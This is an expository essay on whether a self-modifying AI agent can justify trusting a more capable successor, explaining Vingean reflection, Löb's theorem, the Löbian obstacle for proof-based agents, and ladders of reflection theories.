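# Whether an AI system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons with more resources

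## What it means to trust a reasoner one cannot predict

A computer system that writes software, trains models or edits its own code (the predecessor) can hand a task to another system that reasons better than it does (the successor). The successor may have more computing time, more memory or stronger axioms, which is usually the reason for the handover. But before it knows the successor's conclusions, the predecessor needs some justification for expecting them to be right. Theorems in mathematical logic by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb bear directly on whether it can find one, because they limit what a reasoner can prove about reasoners like itself.

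In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the general problem robust delegation. The predecessor decides exactly how the successor is designed, but the successor is much more intelligent once it runs. Royal families face a version of this problem, as do organisations that must keep to their purpose after their founders leave. A single agent that learns for years also faces it, because it relies on a later self that knows far more than it does now.

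In current AI software, the decision is often a yes or no. An agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a newly trained version of the model, and an automatic gate accepts or rejects it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate may be a set of tests or a second model that scores the proposal.

### Why the predecessor cannot look ahead

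Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. In such a domain, an AI system cannot decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor by predicting exactly what it will do and judging whether those actions are good. Chess is an example. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, according to the history in *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not have named its moves in advance. If they could, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhuman mind. An editor returned it, saying that neither he nor anyone else could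 write it.

Deep Blue's programmers still knew how it searched through possible continuations and chose among them, so they had good reason to expect it to play for a win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* separates this knowledge from move predictions by imagining a player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but quite different expectations about who will win. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue suggests a blunder. The observer's knowledge of Deep Blue's strength is therefore knowledge of how it chooses moves, which no list of probable moves contains. A predecessor needs the same kind of knowledge about its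 successor.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry fairly objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's every move by executing its program with pencil and paper. This is true given enormous amounts of time, but a predecessor that predicted its successor this way would have done all of the successor's work itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) similarly argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a predecessor could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. So the principle depends on limited resources, and it does not hold in a game like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play.

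Even a predecessor with ample time would lack a perfect test. Moser and colleagues treat agents as programs and prove that no gate can always return a verdict and accept exactly the updates that are real improvements. This holds even for a crude measure of quality, on which a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. If the current agent scores 0, then for any gate there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that still scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1.

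Simulation works again if the gate evaluates only a finite list of candidates over a fixed number of steps. The guarantee then covers only the score within those steps, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update raises that score but lowers the true score. Their theorem still allows a gate that rejects many good successors but never accepts a bad one. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is of this type, provided that whatever it accepts as proved is true.

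Vingean reflection is reasoning about a mind whose particular outputs one cannot foresee. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a trip to an unfamiliar city, where a driver plans the route and leaves the individual steps to a later self. In a formal treatment, the predecessor may describe the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "for every observation, whatever action the successor then takes will be at least as good as doing nothing". The idea also applies beyond self-modification. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that a chess player who decides to think for another minute is already relying on unpredictable thoughts, on the general ground that those thoughts will aim at winning.

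### More time, more axioms, or another way of reasoning

A successor can outdo its predecessor in several ways, and trusting it requires a different justification for each. If the successor starts from the same axioms (basic assumptions) and only has a faster machine, the predecessor could in principle prove everything the successor proves. The predecessor has no new assumptions to doubt, so it only needs to justify accepting the successor's results without redoing the proofs.

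A successor with stronger axioms can prove some statements that the predecessor could not prove in any amount of time. At least one line of such a proof will rest on an axiom the predecessor has never accepted, so the predecessor has to judge that axiom, as well as check each line, to decide whether the conclusion is true.

A successor might also reason without producing proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complex mechanism, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it may leave. Someone can know exactly which mechanism is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. They call such a reasoner logically uncertain. If a successor reports a 90 per cent chance that the ball will leave by the left-hand chute, the predecessor has no derivation to verify, and a single ball cannot confirm or refute the figure, so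 any trust has to be based on the method that produced it.

### Trusting a conclusion, a reasoner, or a goal

Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives an example that shows how much checking a conclusion differs from trusting the reasoner that reached it. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. To save effort, M builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms and reports back when it has proved A. M still cannot act on the report, because it has learned only that A is provable, and it has no general principle for inferring that a provable sentence is true. M can get the proof and check every line, although it knows in advance how the check will come out. Sometimes even this is infeasible, because there can be a short proof that a proof of A exists while the proof of A itself is astronomically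 long.

Weaver shows that the licence would still be too narrow if it were rewritten so that "A is provable" also permitted the action. M might prove "either A is true, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The action is justified in either case, but the rewritten licence does not permit it.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust about a single statement. One proof system trusts another about a statement φ if it can prove "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". Trusting the reasoner itself means that this condition holds for every φ, including statements nobody has thought of yet. Vingean reflection requires this general trust, at least for every statement on which the successor might act.

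Trusting a successor's reasoning is different from trusting its goals. A successor could prove only true statements about how an electricity grid will respond, and still use them to run the grid for a purpose its predecessor never had. Demski and Garrabrant call the task of giving a successor the right goals value loading, and they treat it separately from Vingean reflection. The two problems overlap in practice. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the problem as building an agent that very probably pursues the same goal after modifying itself, but it identifies the agent's reasoning as the main difficulty, because the agent cannot formally believe that whatever it believes is true.

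*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more recent definition that covers both. Under this definition, one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity and a stated range of possible modifications. Bad reasoning and bad goals would each be a reason to modify the other agent. The definition also applies when a human has to trust an AI system, or when an AI system has to leave humans free to act.

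Most of the formal work nevertheless assumes that the successor shares its predecessor's goals. The question is then whether the predecessor can rely on the successor's reasoning to produce actions that are good by the predecessor's own standard of value. This assumption makes the problem tractable, but a positive result that depends on it is no evidence that a real successor has the right goals.

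### Proof, truth and the reflection schema

Determining exactly what a predecessor can conclude about a successor requires a model of reasoning precise enough to prove theorems about. The standard model of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, does not work here because it assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if such an agent knows its future self will act rationally, it already knows what that self will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, used formal proof instead. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* states that real agents are unlikely to act on proofs alone, but that proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Soares and Fallenstein add that people already use formal logic where they want very high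 reliability, as in autopilot software.

A formal system, or theory, is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, counting, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given number, then it is true of all numbers. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that every number is even or odd. The standard set theory, ZFC, is much stronger. Nearly all ordinary mathematics can be formalized in it, including exact descriptions of computer programs and what they do.

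A statement is provable in a theory if it has a proof in that theory. Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so "PA proves φ" is itself a statement about numbers that PA can express. Logicians write it as □φ. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) means that a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 exists in PA, which is a different claim from 2 + 2 = 4 itself.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction or, equivalently, if it does not prove 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". A successor that reasoned in this enlarged theory would never contradict itself, but it would prove that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 will eventually stop, and it might wait for that program forever. Consistency is therefore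 not enough for a successor whose conclusions are to guide action.

Stating soundness inside a theory takes some care. A single sentence, "everything provable is true", would need a definition of truth for the theory's whole language, and Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define one. The usual substitute is the reflection schema, an infinite family with one member for each statement φ:

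□φ → φ  ("if the theory proves φ, then φ")

Some members are trivial. For example, PA proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. Replacing φ with 0 = 1 gives a nontrivial member, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this member can hold only if PA does not prove 0 = 1, so it amounts to the statement that PA is consistent.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

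Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use these ideas to build a very simple agent, the suggester–verifier agent. It has a theory T, such as ZFC, and a definition in the language of set theory of EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The agent never has to calculate this quantity. It only has to recognise proofs about it. A decision runs as follows:

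1. The agent makes an observation o.
2. A fixed fallback policy supplies a default action f for that observation. The default might be to do nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world.
3. A component called the suggester looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action a together with a proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f).
4. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid the agent takes action a, and in every other case it takes f.

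The suggester can be far more intelligent than the verifier, and nobody has to trust it, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it takes great ingenuity.

Suppose an outsider, such as an engineer, believes that the theorems of T are true and is deciding whether to switch the agent on. If the agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes a suggested action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback, and the engineer, who believes T's theorems, can conclude that it is. So whatever the agent observes, it does no worse than the fallback policy would have done. The engineer can reach this conclusion without predicting any of the agent's actions or knowing how the suggester works, which makes the argument a small but complete example of Vingean reflection. The guarantee applies only to what EU measures, so it doesn't cover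 anything of value that the definition of expected utility leaves out.

Self-modification needs no new machinery, because the agent can rewrite its own code as one of its actions. Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that would turn the agent into a new suggester–verifier agent, with its own suggester, its own fallback policy and a theory T′. For the verifier to accept the rewrite, the suggester has to prove in T that it is at least as good as the current fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares base part of this proof on two assumptions about the environment. The first is that the value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new agent will go on to do, with an allowance for the chance that the agent's machinery breaks down. The second is that the new fallback policy, if the new agent simply followed it, would do at least as well as the current fallback action. The suggester then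 has to prove that the new agent will never do worse than its own fallback policy.

The engineer showed exactly this, and the agent can repeat most of the argument. By inspecting the new agent's code, it can prove in T that, for every observation, the new agent takes either its fallback action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. The first case is immediate. In the second, the agent has to get from "T′ proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". The engineer took that step by relying on a belief about the theory, held from outside it. The agent has only the axioms of T, so it needs them to imply the reflection schema for T′, or at least the instances that compare actions with the fallback.

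The agent does not face this demand in its everyday decisions. When it checks a proof and acts on the result, it follows its program without claiming that T is sound. It needs such a claim when it reasons about proofs it has not seen, as any predecessor must do with its successor. If the new agent is a plain copy, T′ is the same theory as T, and the missing step is T's own reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove an instance of this schema only if it can already prove the φ in that instance.

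## Trying to prove the successor's reasoning sound

Suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with an exact copy, which uses the same theory T and the same definition of expected utility. Take one observation o, with fallback action f, and write G(a) for the target statement EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f), which means that action a is at least as good as the fallback. For any action a that the copy takes in place of f, the argument that the predecessor would like to complete in T has four lines:

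1. If the successor takes a, then it has checked a proof of G(a) in T. Its code gives it no other way to depart from the fallback.
2. If the successor takes a, then □G(a). A proof that someone has checked is a proof that exists.
3. □G(a) → G(a). If T proves that a is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
4. If the successor takes a, then G(a). This follows from lines 2 and 3.

The missing step, line 3, is an instance of T's own reflection schema. An obvious response is to add it to T as an axiom. The new axiom has to refer to the theory that contains it, which looks circular, but a standard construction in logic makes such definitions legitimate. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can extend ZFC in this way to a theory that has the whole reflection schema for itself. However, that theory also proves false statements.

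### Gödel's second theorem rules out the full schema

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then T does not prove its own consistency, written ¬□(0 = 1). *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a version verified by the proof checker Lean. It covers every consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can recognise and which includes IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that restricts induction to statements of the form "there is a number such that…", followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. The theorem applies to PA, which is far stronger than IΣ₁, and also to ZFC, which can reproduce arithmetic inside set theory.

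One instance of the schema, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, expresses T's consistency, so a consistent T cannot prove every instance. The enlarged ZFC includes the schema for itself, so it must be inconsistent.

But the agent does not need the whole schema, because it never has to decide whether 0 = 1, and line 3 only concerns comparisons between actions. Gödel's theorem leaves open whether T could prove the instances the agent needs but not the one about 0 = 1. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove an instance only if it already proves the sentence that instance is about.

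### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem began as the answer to a question that had nothing to do with trust. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and had shown that PA does not prove it, so that it is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove H? Neither answer looks absurd, because H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false. Löb answered the question in 1955 in a four-page article, *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin*. PA proves H, as a special case of a more general fact:

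If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that the hypothesis is that T itself proves □φ → φ, not just that someone outside T believes it.

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the provability conditions:

- First condition: if T proves A, then T proves □A. T can confirm any proof that it has.
- Second condition: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its premise are both provable, then so is its conclusion.
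- Third condition: T proves □A → □□A. If A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies, for any property that T can express, a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. For a given φ, the lemma yields a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves every line of the derivation below, which follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with the intermediate steps spelled out.

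1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by the first condition it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). By the second condition, if L is provable, then so is the statement that L implies.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). The second condition again, this time applied to the implication inside the last box of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is the third condition, applied to L.
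6. □L → □φ. If L is provable, line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 requires, and □φ follows.
7. □L → φ. Line 6 leads from □L to □φ, and the assumption □φ → φ leads from there to φ.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L, so T has now proved L.
9. □L. T has proved L, so by the first condition it proves that L is provable.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false, and end at □φ. The assumption then lets T go from □φ to φ, and the self-reference in L completes the proof.

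With 0 = 1 in place of φ, Löb's theorem states that if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem. The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. So T can prove an instance of the reflection schema exactly when it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* concludes that a proof system can trust itself only about questions to which it already has the answer.

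Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses nonstandard numbers to explain why a theory can fail to prove something as seemingly harmless as "if φ is provable, then φ". The axioms of PA are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures containing further objects, the nonstandard numbers, that come after all the ordinary ones. The sentence □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ. In one of these larger structures, that number may be nonstandard and code a "proof" with infinitely many steps, which gives no reason to expect that φ holds. The axioms cannot exclude this possibility, which an engineer thinking only of finite proofs ignores.

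Löb's theorem can also produce useful proofs. Levine describes FairBot, a program for a two-player game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that the other player will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify from the code that if φ has a proof, then both programs will find one and cooperate, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves φ, and the two programs cooperate. (A version also exists for programs that search only for proofs below a fixed length.) The implication holds because a proof that the programs cooperate causes them to cooperate, whereas a proof that some action is good for an electricity grid has no such effect on the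 grid.

### What an agent with the schema would prove

Löb's theorem applies with the target statement G(a) in place of φ. If T proved line 3 of the predecessor's argument, □G(a) → G(a), for every action a, then applying the theorem to each of these sentences separately shows that T would also prove G(a) for every a. T would then prove that every available action is at least as good as the fallback, which makes the fallback the worst policy possible, as Fallenstein and Soares observe.

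For an electricity grid, the fallback might be to leave the settings alone, and one available action might cut the power to every hospital. A theory with line 3 would prove that cutting the power is at least as good as leaving the settings alone. The suggester could find this proof, and the verifier would accept it because it is valid in T. If T could also prove from the definition of expected utility that cutting the power is worse, it would be inconsistent and could prove anything. Restricting the schema to statements about actions therefore does not help, because those instances are enough to make the verifier worthless.

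Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent that acts only on proofs needs the schema to justify handing over to an agent with the same axioms, even when an outsider can see that the handover is safe, but adding the schema lets it justify any action. Moser and colleagues describe research on the obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative to change.

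The same obstacle affects an older and better-known design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot verify a new machine that uses the same theory. It also has trouble evaluating the option of carrying on unchanged, which means relying on a proof checker whose theory it cannot prove consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the checker might approve any policy at all, including, by luck, the best one. The machine cannot prove that this won't happen, so it cannot prove that any particular action is strictly better than carrying on unchanged.

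### What the theorem blocks, and what it leaves open

Löb's theorem still allows the predecessor to check a complete proof that its successor sends and accept the conclusion. For each particular number n, T proves that if n codes a proof of φ, then φ. If n does code such a proof, T proves φ by the same steps, and if it does not, T proves that by a finite check. But unless T already proves φ, it cannot prove the general statement that φ holds if some number codes a proof of it. The predecessor can therefore accept each proof it sees, but it cannot accept in advance every proof its successor might act on.

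The obstacle does not depend on the successor's speed, because □φ means only that a proof exists, however long it would take to find. The agent faces the full obstacle even when the successor is an exact copy running on identical hardware. In the framework that Fallenstein and Soares use, the obstacle arises even when the agent leaves its code alone, because they treat staying unchanged as another choice of successor.

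Giving the successor stronger axioms makes the problem worse. Suppose the successor uses a theory T′ that contains all the axioms of T and some more, and that T could prove that whatever T′ proves is true. T can also prove that every proof in T is a proof in T′. T could then prove its own reflection schema, and Löb's theorem would apply again. However, a theory can prove the soundness of certain weaker theories, which suggests a sequence in which each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor.

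None of this is evidence that T is unsound or that the successor is dangerous. Gödel's second theorem concerns what a system can derive about itself, and for many theories mathematicians can show consistency by a conclusive argument from outside the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises. An engineer who has good reason to believe the theorems of T can still approve the successor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is too broad in taking the obstacle to forbid the full certification of a successor. Löb's theorem rules out only a general certificate that the predecessor derives from the successor's own axioms. If a particular successor is simple enough, the predecessor can work out what it will do and show directly that those actions are good, without line 3. It cannot do this with a more capable reasoner, because it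 cannot predict that reasoner's actions.

The theorem also depends on its three conditions and may fail for a notion of belief that lacks one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the counterpart of the third condition by modeling agents that do not always know whether they know something, and it argues that this suits human-like agents with incomplete information about the world. This may well be right about belief. But a suggester–verifier agent cannot drop any of the conditions, because all three are provable facts about proof in a theory like PA or ZFC. Saitou and Noguchi derive all three as part of their verification.

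### Two repairs that fail

Changing the rule for acting is one way to keep the proofs and avoid the schema. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examine two alternative rules. Write Safe(x) for the statement that action x has an acceptable outcome. The original rule lets an agent take x once it has proved Safe(x). The predecessor then learns only □Safe(b) about an action b that its successor takes, and it cannot infer Safe(b) from that.

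The first repair builds the box into the rule itself. It defines a new condition ψ that refers to its own provability:

ψ(x) ↔ Safe(x) ∨ □ψ(x)

An action satisfies ψ if it is safe or if it provably satisfies ψ. The agent may now take an action x once it has proved ψ(x). At first this seems to give the predecessor what it needs, because when its successor takes b, the predecessor knows □ψ(b), and ψ(b) follows from the definition. One would expect any chain of such appeals to provability to end in an actual proof that something is safe.

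A proof of ψ(x) need not show that x is safe. For every x, the definition of ψ lets T prove □ψ(x) → ψ(x), so by Löb's theorem T also proves ψ(x). The agent can therefore justify any action, even a disastrous one, without looking at its consequences. The mention of safety in ψ(x) plays no part in this proof, and without it ψ(x) is the sentence from Henkin's question. The same mechanism lets two FairBots cooperate.

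The second repair avoids the circular definition by accepting nested claims of provability instead. The formula □ᵏSafe(x) means "it is provable that it is provable that… x is safe", with k boxes, and k = 0 gives plain Safe(x). Someone who believes the theorems of T should be satisfied with any number of boxes, since they can remove them one at a time. So the rule lets the agent take x once it has proved E(x), the statement that □ᵏSafe(x) holds for some k.

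This would work if the successor always proved a stack of a definite height. If it proved a stack of five boxes, for example, the predecessor would have a stack of six. But the rule requires the successor to prove only that a suitable height k exists, which it may do without establishing any particular k. The predecessor then knows □E(b), meaning that it is provable that a suitable k exists. To satisfy its own rule, it has to conclude E(b), meaning that a suitable k exists. This is again the step from "provable" to "true". Löb's theorem allows it only if T already proves E(b), so the predecessor still needs the schema that the rule was meant to avoid.

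Both failures have the same cause, whatever condition C the rule uses. The predecessor learns □C(b) about its successor's action b and needs to infer C(b). If T can make this inference for every action, then by Löb's theorem it proves C for every action, and the condition no longer excludes anything. If T cannot make the inference for some action, the predecessor cannot conclude C of that action unless it has already proved it for itself.

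Weaver considers a cruder alternative, a machine that ignores provability and treats any sentence as equivalent to the same sentence with every "it is provable that" deleted. This leads the machine to false conclusions. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. With the provability claims deleted, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to claiming that PA is inconsistent, since 0 = 1 is false. Adding a truth predicate, so that the machine could state directly that what it proves is true, helps little. A predicate that applies only to sentences of the original theory does not cover proofs that use the predicate itself, and a predicate that applied to everything would be inconsistent.

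For a large class of proposals, nobody has to wait for a counterexample. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a simple logic called GL, built around the second condition and Löb's theorem, captures everything PA can prove about its own provability with □ and connectives such as "and", "or" and "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on provability logic, a program can decide whether a given formula follows in GL. Someone who thinks of a new trust principle of this form can therefore have a computer determine whether PA proves it in every case. (Rules like the second repair, which quantify over the number of boxes, fall outside this class.)

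### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four things that a satisfactory solution should provide.

The first is indefinite tiling. An agent should be able to approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on without end. The agents' reasoning power should not decrease along the chain.

The next requirement is coherent belief in general statements. If an agent has proved, in a single general argument, that for every number n it can prove that n has some property, it should be able to conclude that every number has the property. Often an agent can only check cases one at a time, and then the requirement does not apply. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of pi contain no run of a hundred consecutive nines. A computer can check this for any given n, but there may be no uniform reason why it should hold for all of them.

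Reflective trust concerns the agent's own later reasoning. If the agent knows that it could prove a statement, that knowledge should be as useful to it as the proof. Naturalistic trust applies the same requirement to reasoners in the agent's environment, such as the assistant that Weaver's machine M builds.

No theory of the ordinary kind can meet all of these demands as they stand. If reflective and naturalistic trust mean that the agent proves □φ → φ for every φ, Löb's theorem rules out both. Weaver shows that the requirement about general statements also fails for any consistent theory T that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. Take the property "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The following argument can be carried out within T. If n codes no such proof, a finite check shows this, so T proves the statement for n. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything,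 including the statement for n. T therefore proves that it can prove every case. If T could then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Weaver therefore asks for something weaker. An agent that has proved that every case is provable need not assert the general statement, but it should be free to take any action the general statement would permit. Indefinite tiling is less hopeless than the other three. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff construct two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a level fixed at the start. They consider these constructions only a partial answer. Weaver finds them clever but nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

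## Choosing axioms that allow trust to be passed on

Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own reflection schema, but a theory can have the schema of a weaker theory among its axioms. Fallenstein and Soares describe a ladder of theories built in this way. The bottom rung, T₀, is ZFC. Each further rung Tₙ₊₁ contains all the axioms of Tₙ and, for every formula φ(k) about a whole number k, one new axiom:

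∀k (□ₙφ(k) → φ(k))  ("for every number k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k)")

Here □ₙ means "provable in Tₙ". Logicians call this form of the schema uniform reflection. It is slightly stronger than □φ → φ, because a single axiom covers every value of k.

Suppose an agent starts with T₇, and its suggester proposes a rewrite into an agent that uses T₆. The missing step, from "provable in T₆" to "true", is an axiom of T₇, so the first agent can justify the rewrite. The successor can then justify a rewrite into an agent that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh rewrite produces an agent that uses ZFC, which has no such axiom, so this agent faces the Löbian obstacle again. It could still justify a rewrite into an agent that uses PA, because ZFC proves that PA is sound, but that successor could reason only about whole numbers.

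Anyone who believes the theorems of ZFC has good reason to accept the higher rungs. If everything ZFC proves is true, then the new axioms of T₁ are true, so everything T₁ proves is true, and the same argument applies to each later rung. Fallenstein and Soares note that every rung is consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a miniature universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. Every theorem of ZFC then holds there too, and so do the axioms of T₁ and of each later rung.

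A designer could start the agent on rung one billion instead of rung seven. However, staying unchanged also counts as choosing a successor here, so the agent has to move down a rung with every decision. At a thousand decisions a second, it would reach ZFC in less than twelve days.

### Ladders of infinite height

The ladder can continue along the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, and there are far larger ordinals beyond these. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) defines the theory at level α as the starting theory together with the reflection schemas for all levels below α.

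An agent at level ω therefore has the schema for every finite rung. It can hand over to an agent on rung one million, or any other finite rung, but it has to choose a particular one, and that choice limits the number of remaining handovers. An agent at level ω + 7 can make seven handovers before it has to choose. Starting higher only gives the agents more such choices. Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endless descent would have none, so every descent ends after finitely many steps.

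The same fact about ordinals shows how much reasoning power an agent can lose in a single handover. A Goodstein sequence starts from any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

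Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Replacing the current base with ω wherever it appears turns each number in the sequence into an ordinal. Changing the base doesn't change this ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must reach 0.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0. It also proves "for every k, PA proves that the sequence from k reaches 0". The missing step, from there to "for every k, the sequence from k reaches 0", is an instance of uniform reflection for PA. So on a ladder that starts from PA instead of ZFC, the theorem first becomes provable on the second rung.

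Suppose a program answers request number k only after the Goodstein sequence starting at k has reached 0. An agent one rung above PA can prove that the program will answer every request. A successor that uses PA can still prove this for any request it receives, but not for all requests in advance. ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, so successors on the ladder above ZFC can prove it too. They still cannot prove some other statements that their predecessors could. For example, T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent, and T₀ does not.

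Moving to a weaker theory at each handover does have the benefit of preventing endless appeals to other people's proofs. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a mathematician who claims to have proved a theorem by citing a thesis advisor's proof. The advisor had cited an earlier advisor, and so on through infinitely many generations, none of whom ever proved the theorem directly. On a ladder of theories, each appeal to someone else's proof leads to a weaker theory, so the chain has to end with someone who proved the theorem directly.

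### What entitles anyone to the added axioms

On rung seven, the agent's designers supply the soundness of T₆ as an axiom. The agent never derives it, so the designers need a reason to believe it.

Alan Turing studied ladders of this kind in 1939, adding a statement of consistency at each level. He showed that for every true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test on any given number, some theory at level ω + 1 proves it. In 1962, Solomon Feferman added uniform reflection instead and showed that the resulting theories together prove every truth of arithmetic.

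An agent still could not discover every truth by climbing high enough, and Turing's proof shows why. A theory's axioms have to be recognisable by a program, so an agent that uses level ω has to name it with a program that lists the levels below it. For the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, Turing's construction uses a program that tests these even numbers in turn and lists levels 0, 1, 2 and so on as long as every number passes. If a number fails, the program lists the top level, ω + 1, as if it belonged below ω.

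In that case the theory at level ω would contain the theory above it, including the axiom that the theory at level ω is consistent. It would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in the top theory, which has the consistency of the theory at level ω as an axiom, so the top theory proves that no even number fails. But the program names an ordinal only if no even number fails, so anyone who wanted to check the name before relying on the theory would first have to settle whether any even number fails. This problem does not arise for finite levels.

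Many philosophers of mathematics hold that accepting a theory already commits a person to its soundness. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives this from two principles. The first is that two lists of axioms carry the same commitments if a weak theory of arithmetic proves them equivalent. The second is that if this weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms, then anyone who accepts those axioms is committed to "φ(k) for every k".

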